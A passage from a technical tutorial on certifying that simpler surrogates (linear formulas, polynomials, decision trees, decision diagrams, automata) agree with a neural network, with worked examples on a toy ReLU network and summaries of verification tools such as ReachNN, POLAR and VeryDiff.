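If every hidden unit keeps the same on/off state throughout a region, the network is linear there, and that linear function is a surrogate with ε = 0. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) shows how to compute the size of such a region around a given input.

Fix the pattern of on/off states at the input x. Each unit's weighted sum z is then a linear function of the input, and the condition that the unit stays on, or stays off, is one linear inequality. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) describes the resulting region as an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden unit. The distance from x to the edge of a half-space is |z| divided by the length of z's gradient, the vector of its slopes in each feature. The smallest of these distances is the radius of the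 largest ball around x that keeps the pattern:

radius = minimum over all hidden units of |z| / ‖∇z‖

At (0.9, 0.6), N's hidden unit has z = 1 and gradient (1, 1), whose length is √2. The radius is therefore about 0.71, and N is exactly x1 + x2 − 1 within that distance of the point. At (0.3, 0.3), z is 0.1 and the radius is 0.07. If z is zero, the radius is zero.

Leaf boxes need a different measure of distance. Lee and colleagues point out that checking every corner of a box is impractical in many dimensions, because d features give 2^d corners. Checking the half-spaces avoids this. A box that extends r in each direction from x keeps the pattern if, for every unit, r times the sum of the absolute slopes is at most |z|. At (0.9, 0.6) this gives r = 0.5. For a diamond-shaped region, which limits the total change across all features, Lee and colleagues check only the 2d corners.

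These regions can be very small in a large network, because the radius depends on the unit closest to switching. Lee and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that rewards larger regions. The calculation can also understate how far the formula holds. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that the network may compute the same linear function under a neighbouring pattern. Even then, a surrogate for a large region must usually either use many exact pieces or allow some error, although N needs only two exact pieces.

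### Polynomial surrogates

A polynomial can follow some of the network's curvature without dividing the region. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, build one for a neural network controller from the network's outputs on a grid. With a single input between 0 and 1, the *Bernstein polynomial* of degree d for a function f is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to d

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. With several inputs, the weights for the individual features multiply. Nothing in the formula depends on the activation function, so ReachNN also handles networks that mix ReLU units with smooth ones.

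For N with degree 1 in each feature, the grid consists of the square's four corners, where N is −0.5, 0, 0 and 1. The polynomial is

P(x) = −0.5 + 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.5x1x2

P's largest error is 0.281, at (0.25, 0.25). To prove a bound without knowing this, ReachNN uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, a number such that moving the input by a distance t changes the output by at most Lt. For N, L = √2. A general theorem bounds the error by (L/2) · √(1/d1 + 1/d2) times the longest side of the box, where d1 and d2 are the degrees. For P this bound is 1, more than three times the true error. The bound shrinks slowly as the degrees increase, and proving an error of at most 0.1 would take degree 100 in each feature.

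ReachNN's other bound divides the box into cells, measures the error at the centre of each and adds an allowance, based on L, for how much the error could grow between the centre and the cell's edge. With a 100 by 100 grid on the square, the allowance is 0.02 and the resulting bound is about 0.30. Unlike sampled fidelity, this bound is proven for every point, because L limits how much the error can change between samples. But it takes 10,000 evaluations, and that number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Reducing the allowance to 0.01 takes 200 cells per side for N, or 40,000 in total. For a similar network that adds up four inputs, the same allowance would take 400 cells per side, or about 26 billion in total.

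The allowance can also make up most of the error bound. On one test problem, the polynomial for a ReLU controller differed from the network by around 10⁻¹² at sampled points of a small box, probably because the network was linear there, but the error bound reported for that controller was 0.009. Large Lipschitz constants make the problem worse. With an estimated L of 874.5, the bounds on a controller for an inverted pendulum became useless after ten control steps. Huang and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the first, with L at most 14.7, and obtained much tighter bounds. However, those bounds apply to the second network, and the researchers checked its agreement with the original only in simulations.

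*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) avoids the grid over the inputs by propagating a polynomial and an error interval through the network, much as the zonotope method propagates a linear function. Each activation function has one input, so computing its polynomial takes little computation. For an undecided ReLU, the Bernstein polynomial p never falls below the function, and the gap is largest at z = 0, where it equals p(0). Lowering the polynomial by p(0)/2 therefore limits the error to p(0)/2 in either direction.

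At degree 1, this is the zonotope rule. For N, degree 2 gives the surrogate 0.125s² + 0.5s − 0.6406. Its error is at most 0.141 and it mislabels about 2% of the square, compared with 0.1875 and 8% for the best linear surrogate. Degree 4 reduces the error to 0.079.

POLAR also records how each layer's weights transform the earlier errors and converts the result to an interval only when necessary. In a test on a quadrotor with 12 state variables, delaying the conversion made the final error interval about eight times narrower at one setting. The tool verified every problem in its comparison, including three that ReachNN's successor couldn't handle because their controllers had several outputs. Wide regions were still difficult. When the range of starting states was eight times as wide, only the full method with degree 4 finished, and its running time rose from 270 to 1,271 seconds. These times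 cover the whole simulation of the controlled system, including the construction of the surrogate.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

A surrogate can also be a smaller or simplified copy of the network. *Differential verification* bounds the difference between the two networks at every layer. Bounding their outputs separately wastes information, because much of the error is common to both.

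For example, let N′(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.49) − 0.5, which changes one constant in N by 0.01. The true difference N′ − N is between 0 and 0.01. If the zonotope method handles the networks separately, each hidden unit gets its own error symbol, and subtracting the results proves only that the difference is between −0.370 and 0.385. The differential method starts from the difference between the two weighted sums, which is exactly 0.01. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers or reverses their order, so N′ − N must be between 0 and 0.01.

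In general, write Δ for the difference between the two networks' values at one layer, and y2 for the second network's values there. If the next layers have weights W1 and W2 and constants b1 and b2, the difference between their weighted sums is

W1Δ + (W1 − W2)y2 + (b1 − b2)

The first term propagates the difference from earlier layers, and the others add the difference introduced by this layer, which is small if the weights are similar. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows that the method proves a difference of exactly zero for two identical networks, whereas bounding each network separately accumulates error.

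Earlier tools differed mainly in how they treated ReLUs. According to *SimCert* (2026), ReluDiff replaced the difference between the two networks at an undecided ReLU with numerical bounds, while NeuroDiff kept more precise linear bounds. Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, represents the difference as a third zonotope alongside one for each network, and tracks which errors the three zonotopes share.

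With the third zonotope, VeryDiff proved far more claims of ε-agreement on image classifiers. On digit networks with 5% of their nodes removed, it proved 352 claims with the third zonotope and 23 without it, while the general verifier α,β-CROWN proved 175. On smaller networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which have five inputs, VeryDiff proved 150 claims with the third zonotope and 149 without it.

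Teuber and colleagues also compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN on pruned particle-physics networks. Each tool tried to prove claims that two networks choose the same class wherever the first is sufficiently confident. VeryDiff proved 77 claims and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the claims that both proved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.5, though that median covers at most 18 claims. The third zonotope can't explain all of VeryDiff's advantage, because VeryDiff still proved 73 claims without it. The networks were small, with at most 160 hidden units.

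### Why Top-1 equivalence gains nothing

For exact label agreement, the third zonotope made VeryDiff slower. On one set of digit networks, VeryDiff proved 1,401 claims with the third zonotope and 1,433 without it. Teuber and colleagues argue that this is a limitation of differential verification in general.

Suppose the method proves that the two networks' leads for a class over its rival differ by at most d. If the first network's lead is only known to be at least zero, the second's could be as low as −d, so the bound does not prove that the second network predicts the same class. If the first network's lead is at least t, the second's is at least t − d, which is positive when d is less than t. A small d can therefore prove agreement outside a margin band around the decision boundary, but not right up to the boundary.

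A very wide band also reduces the benefit of differential bounds. As the required confidence approached 100%, the claims covered fewer inputs and became easier to prove without them. Teuber and colleagues expect the largest speedup at some confidence threshold between 50% and 90%.

### Surrogates with a different structure

The speedup depends on how similar the networks are. In tests on networks that classify grains of rice, VeryDiff's median speedup from the third zonotope was more than 100-fold when the absolute weight differences summed to less than 20. The speedup shrank when the sum exceeded 100, and when the networks had four hidden layers instead of two. A small network trained from scratch to imitate a large one may have entirely different hidden units, so there is little reason to expect a similar speedup.

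A linear formula has no hidden units to pair with the network's, but it does share the inputs. On the square, s − 1 equals 0.5e1 + 0.5e2. Subtracting this from the zonotope for N gives

N(x) − (s − 1) = 0.0625 − 0.125e1 − 0.125e2 + 0.1875e3

which lies between −0.375 and 0.5. The true range is 0 to 0.5, so the upper bound is exact and the lower one is loose. Most of the input terms cancel, but the error from the ReLU remains. A tree leaf with a constant output has no terms that could cancel. Certifying it only requires bounds on the network over the leaf box, and differential verification has nothing to add.

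The method does apply to a surrogate that has the same weights as the network but different activation functions. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) replaces activation functions with polynomials so that a network can run on encrypted data, because the encryption scheme allows addition and multiplication but not max(0, z). The paper extends VeryDiff to bound the difference between the original network and its polynomial version. These surrogates are not meant for human readers, but they are a demanding test of the method.

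Each polynomial is accurate only over a fixed range and grows rapidly outside it. Designers usually estimate the range from samples. When Kern and colleagues built a digit classifier this way from one data set and ran it on another, 5.2% of the new images pushed some unit outside its range. For a larger photograph classifier, small rotations and added noise raised the share to 46.7%. With proved ranges, no image pushed a unit outside its range. The proof has to include the errors from earlier polynomials, because they affect the inputs to later units.

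The certified errors depend heavily on the activation function. GELU is a smooth alternative to ReLU, and polynomials approximate it much better because it has no kink.

| Network | Polynomial degree | Certified error, ReLU | Certified error, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home credit, 64 + 32 hidden units | 27 | 0.75 | 0.0000038 |
| Digits, 4 layers of 256 | 119 | 2.93 | 0.00031 |
| Digits, 6 layers of 256 | 119 | 9.34 | 0.046 |
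| Photographs, larger network | 247 | 111.4 | 18.6 |

Sampled scores from the photograph networks ranged from about −15 to 20, so an error bound of 111 is too large to be useful. The polynomial version of the ReLU network was still as accurate as the original, at 76.3%, so the bound is probably far larger than the real error. A failed certificate here is not evidence of a bad surrogate. A GELU network can't substitute for a ReLU network already in use, but someone who expects to need a certificate can consider this difference before training.

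### Splitting the region when bounds are loose

Smaller boxes tighten these bounds, just as they make a solver's queries easier. If the user cuts the unit square into quarters, N's hidden unit is undecided only in the quarter where both inputs are at most 0.5. There z ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and the zonotope rule gives an error of 0.125. In the other three quarters, N is linear and the error is zero.

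Further cuts are needed only along the line s = 0.5, where the unit switches. In each box that this line crosses, the error is a quarter of the box's side. With sides of 1/32, the line crosses 16 boxes and the error is below 0.008.

With more inputs, choosing which feature to split matters. VeryDiff estimates each feature's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through the undecided units, then multiplies the total by the feature's range and splits the feature with the highest result. Better bounds can save more time than faster splitting. On one pair of particle-physics networks, VeryDiff finished a proof in 300 seconds with differential bounds. Without them, it made four times as many splits in ten minutes but certified only 19% of the region.

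The error of 0.008 is for a surrogate that uses a different linear formula in each box. If a single formula must cover the whole square, splitting can tighten the proven error bounds without changing the formula's actual error. For s − 1, cutting the square into quarters raises the lower bound on N(x) − (s − 1) from −0.375 to −0.25, and more cuts bring it closer to the true minimum of 0. The upper bound stays at 0.5 however many boxes are used, because the surrogate is wrong by that much at the origin.

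## Repairing a surrogate with counterexamples

When a check fails, the solver returns an input on which the surrogate and the network disagree. The user can correct the surrogate at that input and check it again. Repeating these steps can end in a proof of agreement, but for some pairs of network and surrogate, such as N and a tree with single-feature splits, the process never ends.

### The loop

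1. Fit a surrogate g to a set of inputs that the network has labelled.
2. Ask the *equivalence query*: does g equal the network on the region R, and if not, where do they differ? For a tree, this means running the leaf queries.
3. If the solver proves agreement, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the counterexample to the set with the network's label. Either fit a new surrogate or split the leaf that contains the counterexample, then go back to step 2.

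The proof comes entirely from the last query. The user can fit the surrogate with any method, however unreliable, because a bad surrogate will fail the query. The solver has to examine the network itself and cover every point of R, because a false "yes" would invalidate the proof, whereas a false counterexample only wastes a round.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, ran the solver on the surrogate instead. They extracted tree-based models from networks that control, for example, a taxi on a grid, and used Z3 to search for suspicious behaviour, such as an endless loop in which the taxi never collects a passenger. Z3 found thousands of examples within minutes on the trees, but could not solve even very small problems that included the network. The researchers then replayed each example on the network and confirmed that many also occur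 there. But finding no example in the tree doesn't rule out the behaviour in the network, and the researchers call the method unsound.

The loop may never end if the fitting step allows errors. An ordinary tree learner allows a few, so the new tree may still be wrong on one counterexample among 10,000 examples, and the solver can then return the same counterexample in every round. The new surrogate therefore has to agree with the network on every counterexample found so far.

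### When the loop must end

*Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Neider and Ghosh, 2020) imposes this requirement in a tool called pacX. The tool looks for a logical formula that, within a region, is true exactly where the network chooses a given class. The user supplies a grammar of allowed formulas, and a synthesis program searches for one that fits all the counterexamples.

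If the grammar allows only finitely many formulas, the loop must end. Each counterexample permanently eliminates the current formula, because later formulas have to fit that counterexample. Eventually a formula passes the check, or the synthesis program reports that none is left.

It is useful to learn that no surrogate fits the collected inputs. For example, suppose N gives label 0 to (0.2, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.2), and label 1 to (0.4, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.4). A tree with one split can't match all four labels. If it splits on x1, the two points with x1 = 0.7 share a leaf but have different labels, and if it splits on x2, the same happens to the two points with x2 = 0.7. Once the loop has collected these four inputs, the user knows that every tree with one split disagrees with N somewhere. For the fitting step, the user could adapt solvers that find optimal trees for a training set. Vidal and Ferry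 suggest reusing these solvers with the original model's outputs in place of the training labels.

With an infinite grammar, the loop may never end, even if an exact formula exists. Suppose the network answers 1 exactly when x1 + x2 > 1, and the surrogate has the form "answer 1 if x1 + x2 > c". The learner sets c halfway between the largest sum known to have label 0 and the smallest known to have label 1. If those sums start at 0 and 1.9, the first guess is 0.95. Each counterexample at least halves the gap between the two sums, but c may approach 1 without ever reaching it. If the learner instead tries the values with the fewest decimals first, it tries 0, gets a counterexample, tries 1 and succeeds. Neider and Ghosh's other condition for termination generalises this idea by requiring the synthesis program to always return the simplest formula that fits, according to a fixed order. The loop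 then ends if an exact formula exists and only finitely many formulas come before it.

pacX itself doesn't produce a proof, because it answers the equivalence query with random tests. Neider and Ghosh chose testing because they considered exact reasoning about realistic networks intractable, and because users may not have access to the network's weights. In round i, the tool draws

(i · ln 2 − ln δ) / ε

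new inputs, rounded up. If all of them pass, the formula's error rate is below ε with confidence of at least 1 − δ. For an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the first round takes 369 tests and the tenth takes 993. The number grows because every round gives a bad formula another chance to pass by luck. With this schedule, that chance is at most δ/2^i in round i, and these chances add up to less than δ. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Large Language Models* (2023) extracts rules of the form "if A and B, then C" from language models in a similar way, and its guarantees are also probabilistic. If a solver answered the queries instead, the same loops would end in proofs.

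### An exact diagram of a binarized network

Exact agreement is possible when every input feature is a yes-or-no value, since a region then contains finitely many inputs. In 2019, Shih, Darwiche and Choi used the counterexample loop to learn a diagram that gives the same output as a binarized network on every input in a region.

A *binary decision diagram* tests one yes-or-no feature at a time, like a decision tree, but its branches can rejoin. In an *ordered* diagram, every path tests the features in the same order. For example, a unit might output 1 if at least two of its three inputs are 1. After two tests, the output is 0 if neither input was 1, and 1 if both were. If only one was 1, the third input decides the output, so the paths "1, 0" and "0, 1" lead to the same node. The diagram has four test nodes, while a tree needs five.

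The difference in size between a decision diagram and a tree grows quickly. *BDD4BNN*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), uses k(n − k + 1) test nodes for a unit that needs at least k of n inputs to be 1. With 64 inputs and a threshold of 32, that is 1,056 nodes, while a tree for the same unit would have about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ leaves.

Once the order of the features is fixed, each function has only one *reduced* diagram, in which no two nodes represent the same function and no test is redundant, so the learner has a single target. Its method derives from Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning automata, which uses *membership queries* to request the label of one input and *equivalence queries* to check whether the current guess is right. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), the algorithm learns an automaton with m states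 in time polynomial in m and the length of the longest counterexample. Later researchers adapted it to ordered diagrams.

The three-input unit shows how a counterexample adds a node. Suppose the first guess is a diagram that always outputs 0, and the solver returns (1, 1, 0), which has label 1. The guess doesn't distinguish between the two values of the first feature, so the learner changes that feature and queries the label of (0, 1, 0), which is 0. The continuation "1, 0" therefore gives different labels depending on whether the first value is 1 or 0. A correct diagram must send those two first values to different nodes, so the learner adds a node to separate them.

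Every separation is based on evidence of this kind, so the guessed diagram never has more nodes than the correct one. Each counterexample adds at least one node. If every path tests every feature, the loop therefore ends after fewer counterexamples than the correct diagram has nodes.

Shih, Darwiche and Choi answered the equivalence queries with a SAT solver, which decides whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a set of logical clauses. Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023) explain in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* that the method translates both the network and the diagram into clauses. Further clauses restrict the input to the region and require the network and the diagram to give different labels. The network can be translated exactly because Narodytska and colleagues showed in 2018 how to write a binarized network as a logical formula.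 If the solver proves that the clauses have no solution, the diagram and the network agree on every input in the region.

For their experiments, Shih, Darwiche and Choi trained networks with smooth activation functions to recognise handwritten digits. They then replaced those functions with step functions and kept the weights, so the certificate covers the modified network and not the one they trained.

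Zhang and colleagues describe the method as limited to toy networks, with for example 64 inputs, 5 hidden units and 2 outputs, and to relatively small regions. They report that it took 403 seconds on a network of this size when the region contained all images that differ from a given one in at most six pixels, which is about 83 million of the 2⁶⁴ possible images. A simple program could probably run such a small network on all 83 million in less time, but it would produce a list of labels, whereas the diagram is a compact description that can also be used to count the inputs with each label.

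Zhang and colleagues build the diagrams directly from the network's weights, without a learner. This took about 3 seconds for a somewhat larger network with 64 inputs and the same limit of six pixels. When the diagram had to cover all possible inputs, a network with 36 inputs took about three hours and filled the software's memory with 153 million nodes, and one with 64 inputs did not finish in eight hours. A diagram that large isn't much use as an explanation, even if it is exact.

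The order of the features can greatly affect the diagram's size. Suppose a function checks whether two ten-bit strings are equal. If the diagram tests the first bit of each string, then the second bit of each, and so on, it has 32 nodes, including the two answers. If it tests one whole string before the other, it has 3,071, because it needs a separate branch for each possible first string. Finding the best order is NP-hard. Tang and colleagues don't choose an order in advance. Their method converts each unit separately, picking a feature for each layer as it builds the diagram and merging nodes with similar shares of label 1. It learns from all 2ⁿ possible inputs to a unit with n inputs, which makes the result exact but limits n.

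### An equivalence check that can't prove agreement

Angluin's algorithm also works with a weaker equivalence check, but it then no longer proves that the surrogate agrees with the network. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) applies the algorithm to recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers, after each symbol. The surrogate is a finite automaton, which also reads one symbol at a time but has only finitely many states. Both models accept or reject each string.

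Membership queries are easy because the network can classify any string. Weiss and colleagues thought exact equivalence queries were likely to be intractable, so they compare the automaton with a second approximation of the network. They divide the network's possible states into cells, starting with a single cell, and explore what the network does from one sampled state in each. If the automaton and this cell model conflict, they run the network on the strings involved. Either the automaton is wrong and they have a counterexample, or a cell combines states that behave differently and they split it in two. The check ends when the automaton and the cell model agree.

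Every counterexample is real, because it has been checked against the network's output. This makes the method good at finding faults. It found new strings that some networks misclassified, even though those networks were 100% accurate on their training and test data.

However, Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the automaton and the cell model can agree while both differ from the network. For example, a network might accept the empty string and every string of one symbol, but reject some longer ones. The learner's first automaton accepts every string. In the basic version of the check, the only cell already contains every state the exploration has reached, so the exploration stops after strings of one symbol. It finds no conflict, so the check wrongly returns "equivalent".

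*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes an approximation with the opposite strengths. It merges neurons to produce a smaller network, built so that any claim proved for the smaller network also holds for the original. Some counterexamples, however, occur only in the smaller network. The method tests each counterexample on the original and uses the false ones to decide where the smaller network has to be more precise. A repair loop can use this kind of approximation and still end in a certificate.

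### Quartering the unit square

The simplest way to repair a tree surrogate for N is to cut every undecided box into quarters. The loop starts with a one-leaf tree for the whole square, which fails with either label. The first round cuts the square at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.5. The lower left quarter passes with label 0 and the upper right quarter passes with label 1. The diagonal runs through the other two, so they remain undecided.

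In each smaller square on the diagonal, two quarters again pass and two don't, so each round doubles the number of undecided squares and halves their total area. Quartering a square adds three leaves. After m rounds, the tree has 3·2^m − 2 leaves, and a fraction 2^−m of the region is undecided.

| Rounds | Leaves | Undecided squares | Undecided share of the region | Largest score of N where the tree may be wrong |
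|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 22 | 8 | 12.5% | 0.125 |
| 5 | 94 | 32 | 3.1% | 0.031 |
| 7 | 382 | 128 | 0.8% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 3,070 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.001 |

After seven rounds, the user has proved that the tree's label matches N's on 99.2% of the input square. The other 0.8% consists of smaller, undecided squares. Either label is wrong on half the area of each, so the tree disagrees with N on 0.4% of the input square. More rounds cannot reduce this to zero.

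Adding a margin band, within which any label is acceptable, makes the loop stop. An undecided square with side h has scores between −h and h, so it passes once h is no larger than the margin. With a margin of 0.01, every leaf passes after the seventh round, when the squares have sides of 1/128. The resulting claim covers the 98% of the input square where |N(x)| exceeds 0.01.

The same argument works for any network with a Lipschitz constant L and a single score. A point with a score above η and a point with a score below −η must be more than 2η/L apart. A box whose diagonal is at most 2η/L can't contain both, so some label is acceptable throughout it. Repeatedly splitting boxes along every feature must therefore end, provided the solver finishes each query.

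Repair may not end soon enough to be useful. With d features that all affect the label, each round multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2^(d−1) but only halves the share of the input region they cover. With five features, seven rounds could leave roughly 16⁷, or 268 million, undecided boxes.

Verifiers run a similar branch-and-bound search inside each query, as in *Closing the Loop* (2026), but that search stops at the first counterexample. The repair loop instead relabels the failed piece or splits it further. The loop can't always reuse the verifier's pieces as leaves, because many verifiers split on whether a hidden unit is on or off. For N, that split follows the slanted line x1 + x2 = 0.5, which a single-feature test can't reproduce.

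### Which counterexample to use

A MILP solver that maximises the disagreement in a leaf also returns the worst counterexample, without extra computation. That point is useful for judging how serious the failure is, but is often a poor place to split. In the four-leaf tree from the first section, the leaf with x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.75 has label 0, and the worst counterexample is its corner (0.5, 0.75). Splitting the leaf at either coordinate of that point leaves one side empty.

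A counterexample well inside the area of disagreement is more useful for repair. In this leaf, N chooses label 1 in a triangle next to the corner. The largest square that fits in the triangle has its centre at (0.4375, 0.6875) and sides of 0.125. If the user splits the leaf at x1 = 0.375, then splits the right-hand part at x2 = 0.625, this square becomes a new leaf with label 1. The new leaf passes the check because x1 + x2 is always more than 1 there. The two splits remove half the disagreement in the original leaf.

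In general, the user can find such a box by starting from any counterexample and expanding a box around it for as long as a verifier can prove that the network's label stays the same throughout. This requires extra queries, but they are often easy because the box is small.

Counterexamples very close to the network's boundary are the least reliable, because rounding may change their labels and introduce errors into the refit. An unrestricted solver may also return hundreds of them along a short stretch of the boundary, each moving a threshold only slightly, instead of more useful points. The user can prevent this by requiring each counterexample to have a margin of at least some η, then lowering η once no counterexamples with that margin remain.

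Other criteria for choosing a counterexample suit other models. Weiss and colleagues always return the shortest counterexample available, because long strings often made the automaton much larger without making it generalise better. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) returns the most probable sequence that violates a requirement. A user who cares mainly about realistic inputs could do the same with a tree, if they have a probability model of the data.

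### Which leaf to repair first

The order of repairs matters when the loop has to stop early. Suppose the user always quarters the square that contains the latest counterexample, and the solver keeps returning points from the same part of the diagonal. The first quartering certifies half of the unit square, the second an eighth, the third a thirty-second. The shares in this series add up to two thirds, so a third of the region stays undecided however long the loop runs. After seven quarterings, 33.3% is undecided. If the user always quarters the largest undecided square instead, seven quarterings complete the first three rounds and leave 12.5% undecided, and the tree has 22 leaves in both cases.

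*BernBRS* (2026), which computes the inputs that can lead a network to given outputs, keeps unfinished pieces in a queue ordered by estimated volume and processes the largest first, in batches. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* uses probability instead of volume. It builds a simplified model of a text generator by leaving out some continuations, then restores those with the greatest impact, defined as the probability of reaching a point in the text times the probability of the continuation left out there. TREPAN used much the same product in the 1990s to decide which node to expand.

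The choice of feature also matters, because splitting a tree on a feature that barely affects the network adds a leaf and leaves the disagreement almost unchanged. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives a small example of the same problem for hidden units, in which splitting on one unit immediately eliminates half of the search, while splitting on another only shows which of two inputs is larger. *BernBRS* estimates how much each possible split would improve its result and takes the best one.

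### Splitting, refitting and cutting back

Splitting a failed leaf leaves the rest of the tree unchanged, so the proofs for the other leaves remain valid. However, early splits are permanent, even if later counterexamples show they were badly placed. Refitting the whole tree can correct them, but it may introduce errors in regions already certified. Suppose the loop has certified the lower left and upper right quarters of the unit square, and a refit moves both thresholds from 0.5 to 0.6. The new leaf with x1 ≤ 0.6 and x2 ≤ 0.6 has label 0, but it contains (0.55, 0.55), which the old tree labelled correctly as 1.

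The user can reuse proofs after a refit by storing each one as a fact about the network rather than the tree. For example, "N gives label 1 wherever both inputs exceed 0.5" stays true when the tree changes. Each stored proof covers a box of inputs, and the user compares these boxes with the new leaves. If a leaf overlaps a box with a different label, every point in the overlap is a counterexample, and no solver is needed to find it. If the labels match, the overlap is already proved. The solver has to check only the parts of the leaf that no stored box covers. The boxes can also serve as training data for the refit, and they carry far more information than single points.

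Storing the boxes separately also lets the user show readers a smaller tree. The user can remove any split, and the certificate still holds on every stored box where the smaller tree gives the proved label. The certified share may shrink, and the user can measure by how much by checking the smaller tree against the stored boxes.

The user can shrink the tree without weakening the claim by merging two leaves under the same split, provided they have the same label and both have passed. Every point of the merged leaf has then already passed in one of the two. Merging is especially effective with a margin band, because small squares on the boundary are flexible, meaning they can take either label. In the seven-round tree with a margin of 0.01, the last quartering of each square produces one certified leaf and one flexible leaf on each side of the x1 split. Giving each flexible leaf the label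 of the certified leaf beside it lets the user merge the four leaves into two. Doing this in 64 squares shrinks the tree from 382 leaves to 254, and it still satisfies the same claim.

Refitting can produce a smaller tree than splitting. With 50 strips, the vertical-strip tree from the section on choosing the claim has 100 leaves. It errs only where |N(x)| is at most 0.01, so it satisfies that claim too. Quartering never produces this tree because it cuts both features at every step. A practical compromise is to use splitting to collect certified boxes, refit occasionally to find a smaller tree, and then check the refitted tree against the boxes.

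### When to stop

Without a limit, the loop can produce a surrogate too large to read. In Weiss and colleagues' experiments, some automata would have exceeded 30,000 states, so the researchers limited time or size and used the last automaton the learner had proposed. They report that these automata still generalised well to their networks in tests, although tests do not prove agreement.

If the surrogate is a tree and its boxes are stored, stopping the repair early still leaves a certificate for the leaves the solver has already proved. The user can report those leaves and the share of the region they cover. Leaves on which the solver timed out should not count towards that share.

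A limit on the number of rounds is easy to set, but users can infer little about the result from it, so it is better to stop based on something they care about. The procedure can stop when the undecided share falls to a target, or when boxes reach a minimum size below which differences between inputs no longer matter in practice. For example, if a sensor measures temperature to the nearest half degree, there is no reason to split an interval of 0.1 degrees.

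It also helps to track how many leaves each round adds relative to the area it certifies. On the unit square, the eighth round would add 384 leaves to certify another 0.4% of the region, whereas the second added six leaves and certified 25%. If the remaining counterexamples all lie close to the network's boundary, a margin band will usually achieve more than further splits. If they have large margins, the surrogate is missing something substantial, and a different kind of test may help more than extra leaves. For N, a single test of whether x1 + x2 exceeds 1 replaces the whole tree and agrees with the network's label everywhere.

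## Choosing the surrogate's size

A repair loop keeps adding leaves until the user stops it, so the user needs to know how much the extra leaves will improve agreement. For the network N on the unit square, a short calculation gives the exact improvement.

### Leaves and agreement on the unit square

The vertical-strip tree from the section on choosing the claim cuts the square into k columns of equal width and splits each at the height where the diagonal crosses the column's middle, so it has 2k leaves. In each column, the diagonal and the split enclose two triangles with legs of length 1/(2k). Their combined area is 1/(4k²), so the tree disagrees with N on 1/(4k) of the square. The diagonal stays within 1/(2k) of the split vertically, so the tree and N disagree only where |N(x)| is at most 1/(2k).

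| Columns | Leaves | Share of the square that disagrees | Margin that excludes every disagreement | Share of the square outside the margin band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12.5% | 0.25 | 56.3% |
| 5 | 10 | 5% | 0.1 | 81% |
| 25 | 50 | 1% | 0.02 | 96.0% |
| 250 | 500 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 99.6% |

Agreement on 99% of the square therefore takes 50 leaves, and 99.9% takes 500.

No other tree with single-feature splits does better with the same number of leaves. If a leaf contains a stretch of the diagonal of width w, it also contains the small square with that stretch as its diagonal, because the leaf is a box. N gives the two halves of this square different labels, so the leaf is wrong on an area of at least w²/2. The widths for all the leaves add up to 1. With L leaves, the sum of the squared widths is smallest when each width is 1/L, so any such tree disagrees with N on at least 1/(2L) of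 the unit square, which is exactly the column tree's disagreement.

Repeated quartering needs about three times as many leaves as a column tree for the same disagreement, but most of the area ends up in leaves that pass an exact check. In a column tree, the diagonal runs through every leaf, so no leaf passes without a margin band, however many columns there are.

A tree that tests whether x1 + x2 exceeds 1 matches the network exactly with two leaves, so for this network the kind of test matters far more than the number of leaves. But slanted tests like this one become harder to read as they involve more features. Most people can understand a weighted sum of two features, but not of thirty.

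### Why more features need so many more leaves

Suppose a network with d features outputs 1 when their sum exceeds some threshold. A tree can cut d − 1 of the features into k intervals each, giving k^(d−1) columns, then split each column once on the last feature. With 25 intervals per feature, this takes 50 leaves for two features, 1,250 for three and about 780,000 for five. Agreement also gets slightly worse as d grows, because the sum of the first d − 1 features varies by (d − 1)/k within a column.

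The general reason is that the boundary between the labels is a surface with one dimension fewer than the region, and the tree needs small boxes along all of it. Only features that tilt the boundary count towards d. If the label depends on a slanted combination of two features out of thirty, the tree is no larger than it would be with only those two features.

Matching the network's scores takes even more leaves than matching its labels, because small boxes have to fill the region instead of just lying along the decision boundary. Where N equals x1 + x2 − 1, a constant can stay within 0.01 of N only on a box whose sides add up to at most 0.02. Such a box has an area of at most 0.0001, so a tree with constant leaves needs at least 8,600 leaves for ε = 0.01, and a grid of 10,000 is enough. For labels, 100 leaves are enough with a margin of 0.01.

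Depth grows much more slowly than the number of leaves. If the splits are balanced, the 50-leaf tree applies at most 6 tests to an input, the 500-leaf tree 9, and the 780,000-leaf tree 21. A reader may therefore be able to follow a single decision in a tree too large to read as a whole, but the solver still has to check every leaf.

### Trees that equal the network everywhere

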